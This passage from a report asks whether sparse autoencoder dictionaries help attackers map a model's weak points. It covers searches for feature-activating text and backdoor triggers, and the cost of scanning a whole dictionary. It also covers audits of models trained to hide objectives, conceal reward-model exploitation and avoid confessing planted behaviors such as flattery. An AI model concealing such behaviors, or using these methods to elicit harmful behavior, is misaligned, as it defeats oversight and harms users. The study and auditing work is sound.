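EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of attempts, and the search without a naturalness penalty recovered it in 2.5%. With about 50 texts per method, the difference is one or two texts. Neither method recovered the longer passwords. The model's response to "blooming" alone doesn't indicate that part of the password is correct, so a search that changes one token at a time has no signal to guide it.

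These searches looked for text that made wrong answers more likely, which is a very indirect clue to a password, and did not use features. Graham and colleagues also tested another model, which answers wrongly when a system log contains signs that someone is auditing it. Searching for text that made wrong answers more likely never produced anything like the trigger. The team then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept along one direction in the activations, on examples of the trigger. When EPO instead searched for text that activated the probe, the text it found led to wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases.

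The search method was therefore good enough once it had the right direction, but finding that direction required examples of the trigger. Contrastive searches for features have the same limitation. In principle, a dictionary could supply the direction without examples if it contained a feature for the trigger and the attacker could identify it, but ContextBench did not test this.

Later work has made progress on finding triggers without SAEs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner tries to extract poisoned training examples that the model has memorized, which avoids guessing a password token by token.

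Another method, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), finds text that resembles a trigger but does not find the trigger itself. One test model repeats a hostile phrase when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method's top result was a group of similar strings about deployment, none of which set off the behavior. An auditor would learn a lot from these strings, even though they would not give an attacker a working message.

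### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to address the failures of earlier searches. It first builds many short texts by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the texts that activate the feature most. It then improves them by replacing tokens, alternating between replacements chosen using gradients and replacements that are likely under the model. To avoid producing ten versions of the same text, it divides the texts into three groups and develops each group separately.

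The team tested ADAPT on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT's text activated the feature more strongly than text from the gradient search for 70.4% of features, from EPO for 78.6%, and from BEAST, which builds text only by adding likely tokens, for 84.0%. These figures compare the methods and don't measure how many features ADAPT activated successfully.

EPO lost to the plain gradient search on 63% of features in Cardoso and colleagues' tests, although it had won on 92% in ContextBench. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. ContextBench counted only text within its range of naturalness, which excluded most of the gradient search's output, while Cardoso and colleagues counted any text. They also gave the gradient search six independent attempts per feature.

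Their results cast doubt on whether the naturalness penalty helps people interpret features. In the gradient search, stronger penalties led to lower activations. Three people rated how clearly the texts showed what a feature responds to, and a moderate penalty made no noticeable difference to their ratings. The texts that activated a feature most tended to be the clearest, with or without the penalty. An attacker might still want natural text, because a filter can easily detect gibberish.

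ADAPT can also target two features at once. For a feature about Marvel films and one about magnets, it produced garbled text containing "Stark magnet", a reference to the Marvel character Tony Stark. But some pairs of features can't be active on the same token, which could limit ADAPT's use for behaviors that depend on many features, such as the translation instruction in SAIF, which worked best with about 15.

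### The cost of covering a whole dictionary

One run of ADAPT takes about 80 seconds on a single Nvidia A40, a data-center GPU. The smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries have 16,384 features per layer, and Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers:

16,384 × 80 seconds ≈ 1.31 million seconds ≈ 15 GPU-days for one layer

15.2 GPU-days × 26 ≈ 394 GPU-days for all layers

A hundred GPUs would finish in about four days. At an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour, this would cost roughly $9,500, which a company or a well-funded criminal group could afford.

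A more thorough search takes much more GPU time. Graham and colleagues used three runs of 150 steps per feature, at about 1.05 seconds per step on a different GPU, or nearly eight minutes per feature. At that rate, searching the same 26 layers would take more than six GPU-years. Even at 80 seconds per feature, a dictionary with a million features would take about two and a half GPU-years per layer, and every run takes longer on a larger model.

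A corpus search is therefore better for covering a whole dictionary, and feature visualization is better for a shortlist. Visualizing thirty candidates, about as many as Vetter and colleagues steered per model, would take 40 minutes. Finding activating text is quick for someone who already suspects certain features, but discovering unknown weak points requires going through the whole dictionary.

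The full search would also leave the attacker with about 426,000 texts, each of which activates a feature but may have no other effect. If the prankster from the first section paired each text with ten ordinary questions to the bank's assistant, there would be about 4.3 million answers to check for pirate speech.

### Activating a feature without producing the behavior

Many features respond to text but have little influence on what the model writes next. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both the response and the influence for 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in early layers mostly responded to the input, features in late layers mostly affected the output, and few did both.

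One of their features is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if completing "primary school". Text that activates this feature would be easy to find but would have no useful effect. Another feature makes the model write about hair, but its top activating words do not include "hair". The text that activates it most may well be text after which the model was already about to mention hair, so a search might only rediscover obvious ways to bring up the subject.

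Backdoors are a good test because researchers know exactly which text produces the behavior. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor, in which a Latin phrase makes the model continue English text in French or German. They trained SAEs on these models and looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests.

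They scored detection with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is perfect. In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features for the French and the German trigger both scored 0.946. But they differed greatly in how much they controlled the behavior. Steering made up to 95% of trigger-free prompts continue in French, but only 7% in German. Removing the selected features reduced switching to French by 38 percentage points and switching to German by 2. The team suggests that the models had seen too little German in training.

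The best detection and steering scores can come from different dictionaries, so they may not describe the same feature. But the general result is clear, and it was even stronger for SAEs trained on the separate components inside each layer. Although many of those SAEs' features detected the trigger reliably, removing them rarely stopped the language switch and amplifying them rarely caused it. Text that activates such a feature might happen to contain the trigger, but the feature's activation would not cause the switch.

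The behavior can also occur without the expected features. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that, after the French trigger, language probes still classify the activations as English through most of the later layers. Someone searching for text that activates a French feature in those layers could miss this trigger.

Text can activate a feature while changing little else in the model. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) could turn more than 60% of their selected features on or off by changing or adding a single token in short texts such as news headlines. Probes on the model's own activations still identified the general subject, such as business news, almost as often as before.

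Li and colleagues conclude that the dictionary's description is more fragile than the model's representation, but their check is fairly coarse. If the new token mentions sport, a sports feature should activate even if the headline is still about business. The result shows that activating a feature is a poor sign that the model now interprets the text differently, but it doesn't prove that the features responded wrongly. The researchers could not activate the features that were initially least active, probably because many of those were dead.

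An optimizer can also reach its target without producing the intended behavior. In another ContextBench task, the search had to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that the model would call the plan "rash". It inserted words about shingles and fever, which made the model more likely to write "rash" in the sense of a skin condition.

### Can text do what steering does?

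Text can apparently activate features as strongly as some steering experiments do. Researchers often set steering strength relative to a feature's maximum activation on ordinary text, and the ContextBench texts reached about three times that maximum on average, though there are doubts about those averages. So the strength of a single activation may not be the main obstacle.

Keeping a feature active for long is harder than activating it on one token. The ContextBench figures describe only the most active token in each text, while steering usually pushes on every token, including those the model is writing. When Graham and colleagues optimized the average activation over the whole text, the three versions of EPO beat the corpus on only 50 to 67% of features, compared with at least 95% for the most active token. That average covers only the prompt, and once the model starts its reply, the attacker's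 text can influence the feature only indirectly.

Text that activates a chosen feature also changes many other activations. Steering can make an assistant talk like a pirate while its other activations still represent a question about mortgages. A message that activates the same feature would probably be full of pirate talk, so the model might comment on the joke or ask what the customer wants.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost certainly no prompt can reproduce the exact internal state that steering produces. There are only countably many prompts, and each produces one set of activations. Activation space is continuous, so the chance that adding a steering vector moves one prompt's activations exactly onto another's is zero. Even if someone designed a vector to force a match at one token, the activations would almost certainly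 differ at the next.

This proof doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker needs only similar behavior from the model, not an identical internal state. Suppose text could produce activations only in steps of 0.001. A randomly chosen target would almost never be an exact multiple of 0.001, but some text would always come within 0.0005 of it. The proof applies even to a push too small to change the model's answers. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt could come.

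In their experiments on three models with up to about a billion parameters, they used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but found no token that matched the steered activations, even at the first position. When they took the closest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it normally. The algorithm considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so the test excludes most prompts an attacker could write.

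The team therefore also tried longer prompts that sometimes made a model behave as if steered. As the behavior became more common, the activations moved further from the steered ones, so the text produced similar behavior through different activations. A feature that works well for steering may be a poor guide to finding text that causes the same behavior, and text that does cause it may not activate the feature much.

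Text can work better than steering for behavior that a model is willing to produce. Arad and colleagues used AxBench, a benchmark that scores how well different methods get a model to write about a given concept. Choosing features by their effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective, but asking for the concept in the prompt scored about twice as high as their best result. A feature dictionary is therefore unnecessary for eliciting behavior that an assistant will provide on request, such as pirate speech. Behavior that the model has learned to refuse is harder to elicit because a plain request fails.

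Shu, Kosuga and colleagues (2025) report in *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation* that SAE features can help guide adversarial text generation, but that the results vary by prompt and layer and have not been tested on other architectures or larger models.

A more direct test would take features known to change a behavior when steered, construct text that activates them as strongly as steering does, and count how often the same behavior follows. Das and colleagues come closest by comparing steering with a text search, but the two methods covered different numbers of prompts, so the comparison can't show how much of a feature's steering effect text can reproduce.

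## What do dictionaries miss or get wrong?

Dictionaries omit many rare concepts and part of almost every activation, and some of their features don't activate on text that fits their labels. Other features have labels that are too broad or wrong. Someone using a dictionary to list a model's weak points can therefore miss some because of omissions or follow false leads from bad labels. Retraining the dictionary also changes the list.

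### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. In the toy recipe example, it was about (0, −0.05, 0.04). No feature represents this error, so it has no label and a search of the dictionary can't find it.

This would matter little if the error were just noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it is, using public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation:

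x − x̂ ≈ Bx

On new activations, the matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the SAEs' error, depending on the dictionary. Random noise would be unpredictable, so the SAEs were consistently failing to capture some of what the activations contained.

The unpredictable remainder, which the team calls nonlinear error, may be harder to remove. In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same size when the number of active features per token was fixed. Engels and colleagues suspect that the features the SAE hasn't learned are mostly in the predictable part. To check, they trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its labels were about 5 percentage points less accurate. Both differences fit their suspicion but are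 small, so the nonlinear part may contain some missing features too.

Both parts of the error affect what the model does. Replacing activations with their reconstructions made the model's predictions worse, and adding back either part improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size. A behavior could therefore depend on information that the dictionary doesn't contain. A larger dictionary would recover some of it, but larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

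### Why rare concepts get no feature

A dictionary has limited room, and training fills it with whatever reduces the loss most. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes this with a simple model. Suppose concept i is present in a fraction pᵢ of activations. Without a feature for it, the SAE incurs a loss of 1 whenever the concept appears. With one, it reconstructs the concept perfectly and pays only the sparsity penalty λ. Adding the feature therefore reduces the average loss by

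pᵢ − λpᵢ = pᵢ(1 − λ)

If λ is 0.1, a feature for a concept that appears once in 1,000 activations lowers the average loss by 0.0009, while a feature for one that appears once in a million lowers it by 0.0000009. The SAE should therefore learn concepts in order of frequency, and experimental results from real dictionaries roughly match this prediction. The formula doesn't account for how much a concept matters for safety, so a dangerous behavior that almost never comes up in the SAE's training text would be among the last to get a feature.

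Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a real model, so it is hard to count the ones a dictionary misses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and the most common was up to 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 features to match the number of directions.

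The TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the true directions, and the other three SAEs, including the JumpReLU type that Google used for Gemma Scope, recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the directions they recovered were among the most frequent. All four SAEs still explained about 71% of the variation, which would normally count as a decent reconstruction.

When every direction was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types still recovered almost none, so rarity wasn't the only problem. The artificial data lacks the correlations between concepts found in real text, so the percentages may not carry over to real models. The experiment still shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the concepts behind them.

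*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialized SAEs that better represent rare concepts in a particular domain. These could help an attacker who already suspects that a model is weak in, say, one area of chemistry, but they wouldn't help the attacker choose which area to examine.

### Splitting and absorption

Even when a concept has a feature, that feature may cover only part of it. One reason is splitting, in which several narrower features divide up a concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope dictionary with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if someone finds all the features, but anyone who finds only one may think it covers the whole concept.

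Absorption leaves a gap that is harder to notice. The same team found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to respond to words starting with S but did not activate on "short". The model could still name the first letter of "short" because a feature for that word also carried the information that it starts with S. Removing the "short" feature interfered with the model's ability to name the letter, but removing it had little effect once the team had taken the "starts with S" component out of the feature's direction.

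Sparsity is the cause, as a small example with two concepts shows. Suppose 25% of a model's activations involve informal language, and 5% involve pirate speech, which is always informal. Informal language has the direction (1, 0) and pirate speech adds (0, 1), so the activation for pirate speech is (1, 1). An SAE with two features can represent this in two ways:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
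|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "informal" feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Its activity on slang | 1 | 1 |
| Its activity on pirate speech | 1 | 0 |
| Direction of the "pirate" feature | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Its activity on pirate speech | 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction of pirate speech | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Average number of active features | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |

Both versions reconstruct everything perfectly, but the one with absorption uses fewer active features, so training pushes the SAE toward it. The "informal" feature then misses a fifth of all informal language. Chanin and colleagues ran a simulation with the same frequencies, and the SAE learned the version with absorption. When the concepts occurred independently, it learned them all correctly.

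If the bank from the first section monitored the "informal" feature to catch unprofessional replies, it would catch slang but miss pirate speech. The feature's strongest examples would not reveal this gap, because they come only from text that activates the feature. Absorption might also help explain why some deception features did not activate when models lied, although the study that found this did not test for absorption.

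Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. The true rate is probably higher than they measured, because they counted only cases in which the main feature was completely inactive and one other feature had clearly replaced it.

### A different list from every training run

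Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed. If dictionaries revealed a fixed set of features inside the model, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds, then matched each feature in one with the most similar available feature in the other. They counted a feature as shared if it and its match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

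By this standard, two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features, and two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When nine dictionaries were trained for the small model from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the closest feature in another dictionary responded to fragments of words.

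A later study gives a more reassuring picture. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared under a new seed. The average was about 75%. GPT-2 is a small model and these dictionaries had only 16,384 features, which probably helped, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries. The type of SAE also mattered:

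| SAE type | Variation explained | Features that reappear in at least 95% of runs | Features that reappear in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early type, penalizing the sum of the entries' sizes | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

More training reduced the share of unstable TopK features, but only to about 8%. A stable dictionary can also be incomplete, because an SAE can miss the same concepts every time. JumpReLU features were more stable than TopK features here, but the JumpReLU SAE found far fewer of the true directions in the artificial test.

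The unstable features seem to matter less on average. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable features, and groups of unstable features four times as large because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Many of them responded to superficial patterns, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. But these are averages over large groups on ordinary text, so a few unstable features could still matter a great deal on unusual text, where one might expect to find unknown weak points.

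Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other dictionaries, but the parts of the activation space they covered did. Similarly, you can describe any position on a city map by how far north and east it is, or by how far northeast and northwest, even though the two systems have no axis in common. A weak point that has one entry in the first dictionary may therefore be a mixture of several entries in the second, with different labels. Someone comparing the two lists might count it twice or fail to recognize it.

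### No canonical set of features

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. The seed experiments are evidence against uniqueness. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the other two properties by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

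One test of completeness copies features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, that feature carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. In one pair of GPT-2 dictionaries, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 features had no close counterpart in the smaller one, which was half the size. One of these features responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

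Larger dictionaries also combine concepts that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each color and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square needs only one. Training favors the second arrangement because using fewer features at once lowers the sparsity penalty, even though the arrangement adds no information. A larger dictionary may therefore add features for new combinations of common concepts before it adds any for rare concepts.

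To see whether real features are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, which suggests that many of the breakdowns were meaningful.

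The number of entries on a list of weak points depends partly on the size of the dictionary. One weakness could appear as a single broad feature in a small dictionary and as a dozen combinations in a large one. This probably helps explain why the number of safety features Weng and colleagues found varied so much with the SAE's settings. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, but an attacker could search all of them.

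### How accurate are the labels?

Earlier sections described two ways to test a feature's label. A language model uses the label to predict either which passages activate the feature (detection) or how active the feature is on each word (simulation). *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a third test, fuzzing, in which the model sees passages with some words highlighted and judges whether those words activate the feature. *SAGE* (2025) also has a model write new sentences based on the label, and counts a sentence as a success if the feature reaches half of its highest known activity on it. This generation test is the most relevant to an attacker, who needs text that activates the feature.

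Detection scores vary a lot between projects. The average was 0.72 in Paulo and Belrose's study and 0.90 for ordinary SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where guessing would give 0.5. Even the higher score overstates how useful a label would be for finding active passages in ordinary text, because half of the test passages activate the feature and very few ordinary passages do. Suppose a feature is active in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and predictions from its label are right 90% of the time for both active and inactive passages. In a million passages, the predictions would correctly identify 900 of the 1,000 active ones but also mark 99,900 inactive ones as active. Fewer than 1% of the passages predicted to activate the feature would actually do so.

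Labels tend to be too broad. A feature might respond to "Tom" only after "Hello", but if the sample contains no other uses of "Tom", the label will probably just mention the name. Testing the label on passages from the same sample won't reveal the mistake. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which language models turned labels into exact search patterns. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

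Some labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Text written to fit that label didn't activate the feature, because it responds specifically to the programming language Dart. Another feature, labeled as third-person singular verbs, responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAEExplainer*'s method produced better labels for both, so errors like these can be fixed.

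Bad labels can also distort later research. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined disagreements between its models' descriptions of features and the existing labels, and attributed 43.5% of them to poor labels and 27% to mistakes by the models.

Automatic checks miss many of these problems. In *DECODE* (2026), experts sorted 233 features by whether and why their labels failed. A baseline method identified only 10% of the features with noisy activity and classified 58% of them as well-explained. *FADE* (2025) argues that any single score can mislead, and combines four. Unlike the tests above, one of these scores measures whether the feature affects the model's output as its label suggests.

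### Good labels on random models

A label can be accurate without reflecting anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues showed this by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and training SAEs on the resulting activations. Although the randomized models can't do anything useful, their features often got label scores close to those of the trained models, especially in the larger models.

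A random network still responds to the same word in a fairly consistent way, so an SAE can find features for individual words, which are easy to label accurately. Giving every occurrence of a word a new random representation reduced the scores almost to chance. Features from the trained models responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features from the random models did not.

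*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, found clearer differences. SAEs for a trained model did better than those for a random one on most, but not all, measures that compare features with known concepts. Some of that advantage comes from the model rather than the dictionary, since linear probes on the activations were also more accurate for the trained model (94%) than for the random one (84%).

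*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained model but made the SAE partly random. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). This version's scores were close to those of ordinary SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts, such as which country Paris is in.

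However, this version is less random than it sounds, because the directions still have a good deal of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a new direction at right angles to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the SAE explained 58% of the variation instead of 85%, and its editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training clearly improves the features, but the usual tests are poor at showing how much.

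Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from a GPT-2 with random weights could also get good label scores, but far fewer of them reappeared under a new seed. A high label score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a real weak point, and an attacker who relied on it would follow many false leads. Retraining the dictionary with another seed is a better check.

### Readings that change too easily

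Small changes to a text can greatly alter which features are active. Li and colleagues changed one token in a text and measured the overlap between the features active before and after. When they chose the token to cause as much change as possible, the overlap fell to between 20 and 30%. By comparison, the miss rate of their probes on the model's own activations rose by at most 4.5 percentage points.

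An attacker chose those tokens, but ordinary rewording also affects which features are active. When Li and colleagues had a language model replace one word with a synonym, roughly 30% of the active features changed. Some change is expected, because many features respond to particular words. The researchers also tracked the most and least active features individually, and none of these switched on or off, so the changes were presumably mostly among features with moderate activity.

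SAEs easily lose features with moderate activity because they use cutoffs. If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 2, a change in its input from 2.05 to 1.95 sets its activity to zero, even though the model's activation has barely moved. Someone who looks for weak points by comparing a few examples could mistake a feature switched off by a small wording change for a difference in behavior.

Fine-tuning can have the same effect. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports that fine-tuning disrupted SAE features even though the model's activations remained highly similar. But most features may survive. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) applied the same dictionary to a Qwen model before and after training on mathematics and found that only a small group of features changed much. Removing those features quickly damaged the model's mathematical ability, while removing random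 ones did not.

More disruptive training can make a dictionary useless. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that after standard fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that links images and text, the old dictionary's reconstructions were worse than no reconstruction, and about 80% of the original concepts had disappeared. Anyone applying an old dictionary to a fine-tuned model should first measure the reconstruction error. A high error is a good reason not to trust the dictionary's labels, though they may no longer hold even if the error is low.

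### What newer designs and larger dictionaries improve

The best method so far for reducing absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. It trains several dictionaries together, each containing all the smaller ones, and each must reconstruct the activations by itself. In the pirate example, the smallest dictionary might have only the "informal" feature. That feature would have to be active on pirate speech, because no other feature could represent it.

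*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites benchmark results for Gemma 2 2B in which the Matryoshka design substantially reduced both splitting and absorption but didn't remove every defect. *Tree SAE* (2026) also found that Matryoshka SAEs and its own design did much better than TopK on both problems, while a third new design did worse. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Google used Matryoshka training for its public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries.

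The Matryoshka SAE does not solve the problem of rare concepts. In the artificial test, it was one of the three SAEs that recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions. It found a few more directions of moderate frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

Larger dictionaries contain concepts that smaller ones lack, such as "make sure", and they reduce the predictable part of the reconstruction error. But they also show more absorption and vary more from seed to seed.

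To reduce that variation, Gerasimov and colleagues combined features from several training runs and kept those most likely to reappear. The new dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. But dropping the less reproducible features might be a mistake for someone looking for weak points, because those features tend to be rarer. Keeping all the features and noting how often each one reappears would be safer.

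### Incompleteness costs defenders more

As the first section noted, one working weakness can be enough for an attacker, while a defender who relies on the list has to find them all. To see how large the difference can be, suppose a model has n weak points and a dictionary reveals each with probability q, independently of the others. Then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

chance of finding all = qⁿ

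With ten weak points, the results are:

| Chance of revealing each weak point | At least one found | All ten found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | practically 0% |
| 10% | 65% | practically 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

The numbers are illustrative, and real omissions are probably not independent. If a dictionary tends to miss rare behaviors, it may miss all ten, which would make the attacker's chances worse than the table suggests. The attacker must also turn an entry on the list into a message that works, so the first or second row may be more realistic than the third. Even so, a dictionary that is nearly useless as a complete list could still help an attacker.

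The other defects also hurt defenders more than attackers. Absorption matters little to an attacker, who can use a feature wherever it works, but it leaves a gap in a defender's monitoring. Retraining with a new seed gives both sides another chance to find a weakness, but for the defender, every new feature is also a sign that the earlier list was incomplete.

False leads waste both sides' time, although an attacker with a private copy of the model can test them automatically. Defenders can also run such tests, and they have protections that don't depend on a complete list. The bank could scan its assistant's replies and block any that contain pirate speech, without knowing which feature or message had produced it.

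## Do dictionaries reveal unknown behaviors better than simpler tools?

In tests so far, dictionaries have seldom helped investigators find a behavior that simpler tools missed. An attacker who wanted to list all of a model's weak points would have to find some that nobody has named. Nobody can measure success at this directly, because there is no complete list to check against. The nearest substitute is an audit, in which researchers train a behavior into a model and see whether investigators who don't know what it is can find it.

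### A game with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known audit, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective was to get high scores from its reward model, the model that rates a chatbot's answers during training. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), Marks's team first trained the model on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

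*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. Those three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. The three used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and questioned the model, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later had AI agents repeat the audit, which made controlled comparisons possible. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model and failed with one trained on text that left out the documents about the Oxford study. The successful SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search the training data for incriminating text. Attackers who download or steal a model usually get the weights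 without the training data, so their position is closer to the case in which the agents failed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an SAE trained only on generic text. Their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and, in some runs, search its training data. A run succeeded if the final report established that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases of reward models. Adding the SAE did not reliably raise the success rate, whichever other tools the auditor had. The SAE revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

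An attacker could exploit a model's reluctance to recommend doctors without knowing where it came from, so features for individual habits could be more useful to an attacker than this success rate suggests. But an attacker could also discover the chocolate habit without a dictionary, by asking the model for a few recipes.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

A single model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, becoming peppier during a conversation, and criticizing AI regulation when a specific law comes up. They trained some versions on sample conversations and others on documents describing the behavior. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

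The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, and then it submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess captured the behavior. With 16 runs per model, each overall rate is based on 896 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
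| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all take the model out of its usual role. For example, text completion gives it raw text to continue instead of a conversation. The helper model writes many varied inputs, runs them and returns the results. Without the helper, the same three tools did no better than ordinary chat (34.5 to 35.0%), often because the agent rarely used them or used them badly. Most of the benefit therefore came from trying many different inputs, which anyone with the weights can do.

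SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The SAE tool ran 50 generic prompts through the model and used Goodfire's public dictionary to list the 50 most active features at each token. A language model then discarded the tokens where those features had no common theme. The team needed several attempts to develop this filter, and even with it, the agent seldom guessed correctly from the features.

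The test may underestimate what a dictionary can do. Goodfire trained its dictionary on the original Llama, before anyone had planted the behaviors. A feature that matters only in discussions of a particular law may never activate on 50 generic prompts. Haiku 4.5 is also a fairly weak investigator by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use such tools better. But more capable agents would presumably also learn more from ordinary chat.

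The SAE helped most with a model that had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation and had received the less effective training against confessing.

| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with a helper model | 15 |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 15 |

The SAE listed features for AI governance and criticism of government systems, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became apparent. A map of weak points should provide leads like this. But an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, provided them more reliably, as did two tools that don't use activations.

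More attempts could also have made up for the lack of a dictionary. If a run with ordinary chat succeeds 1 time in 16, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

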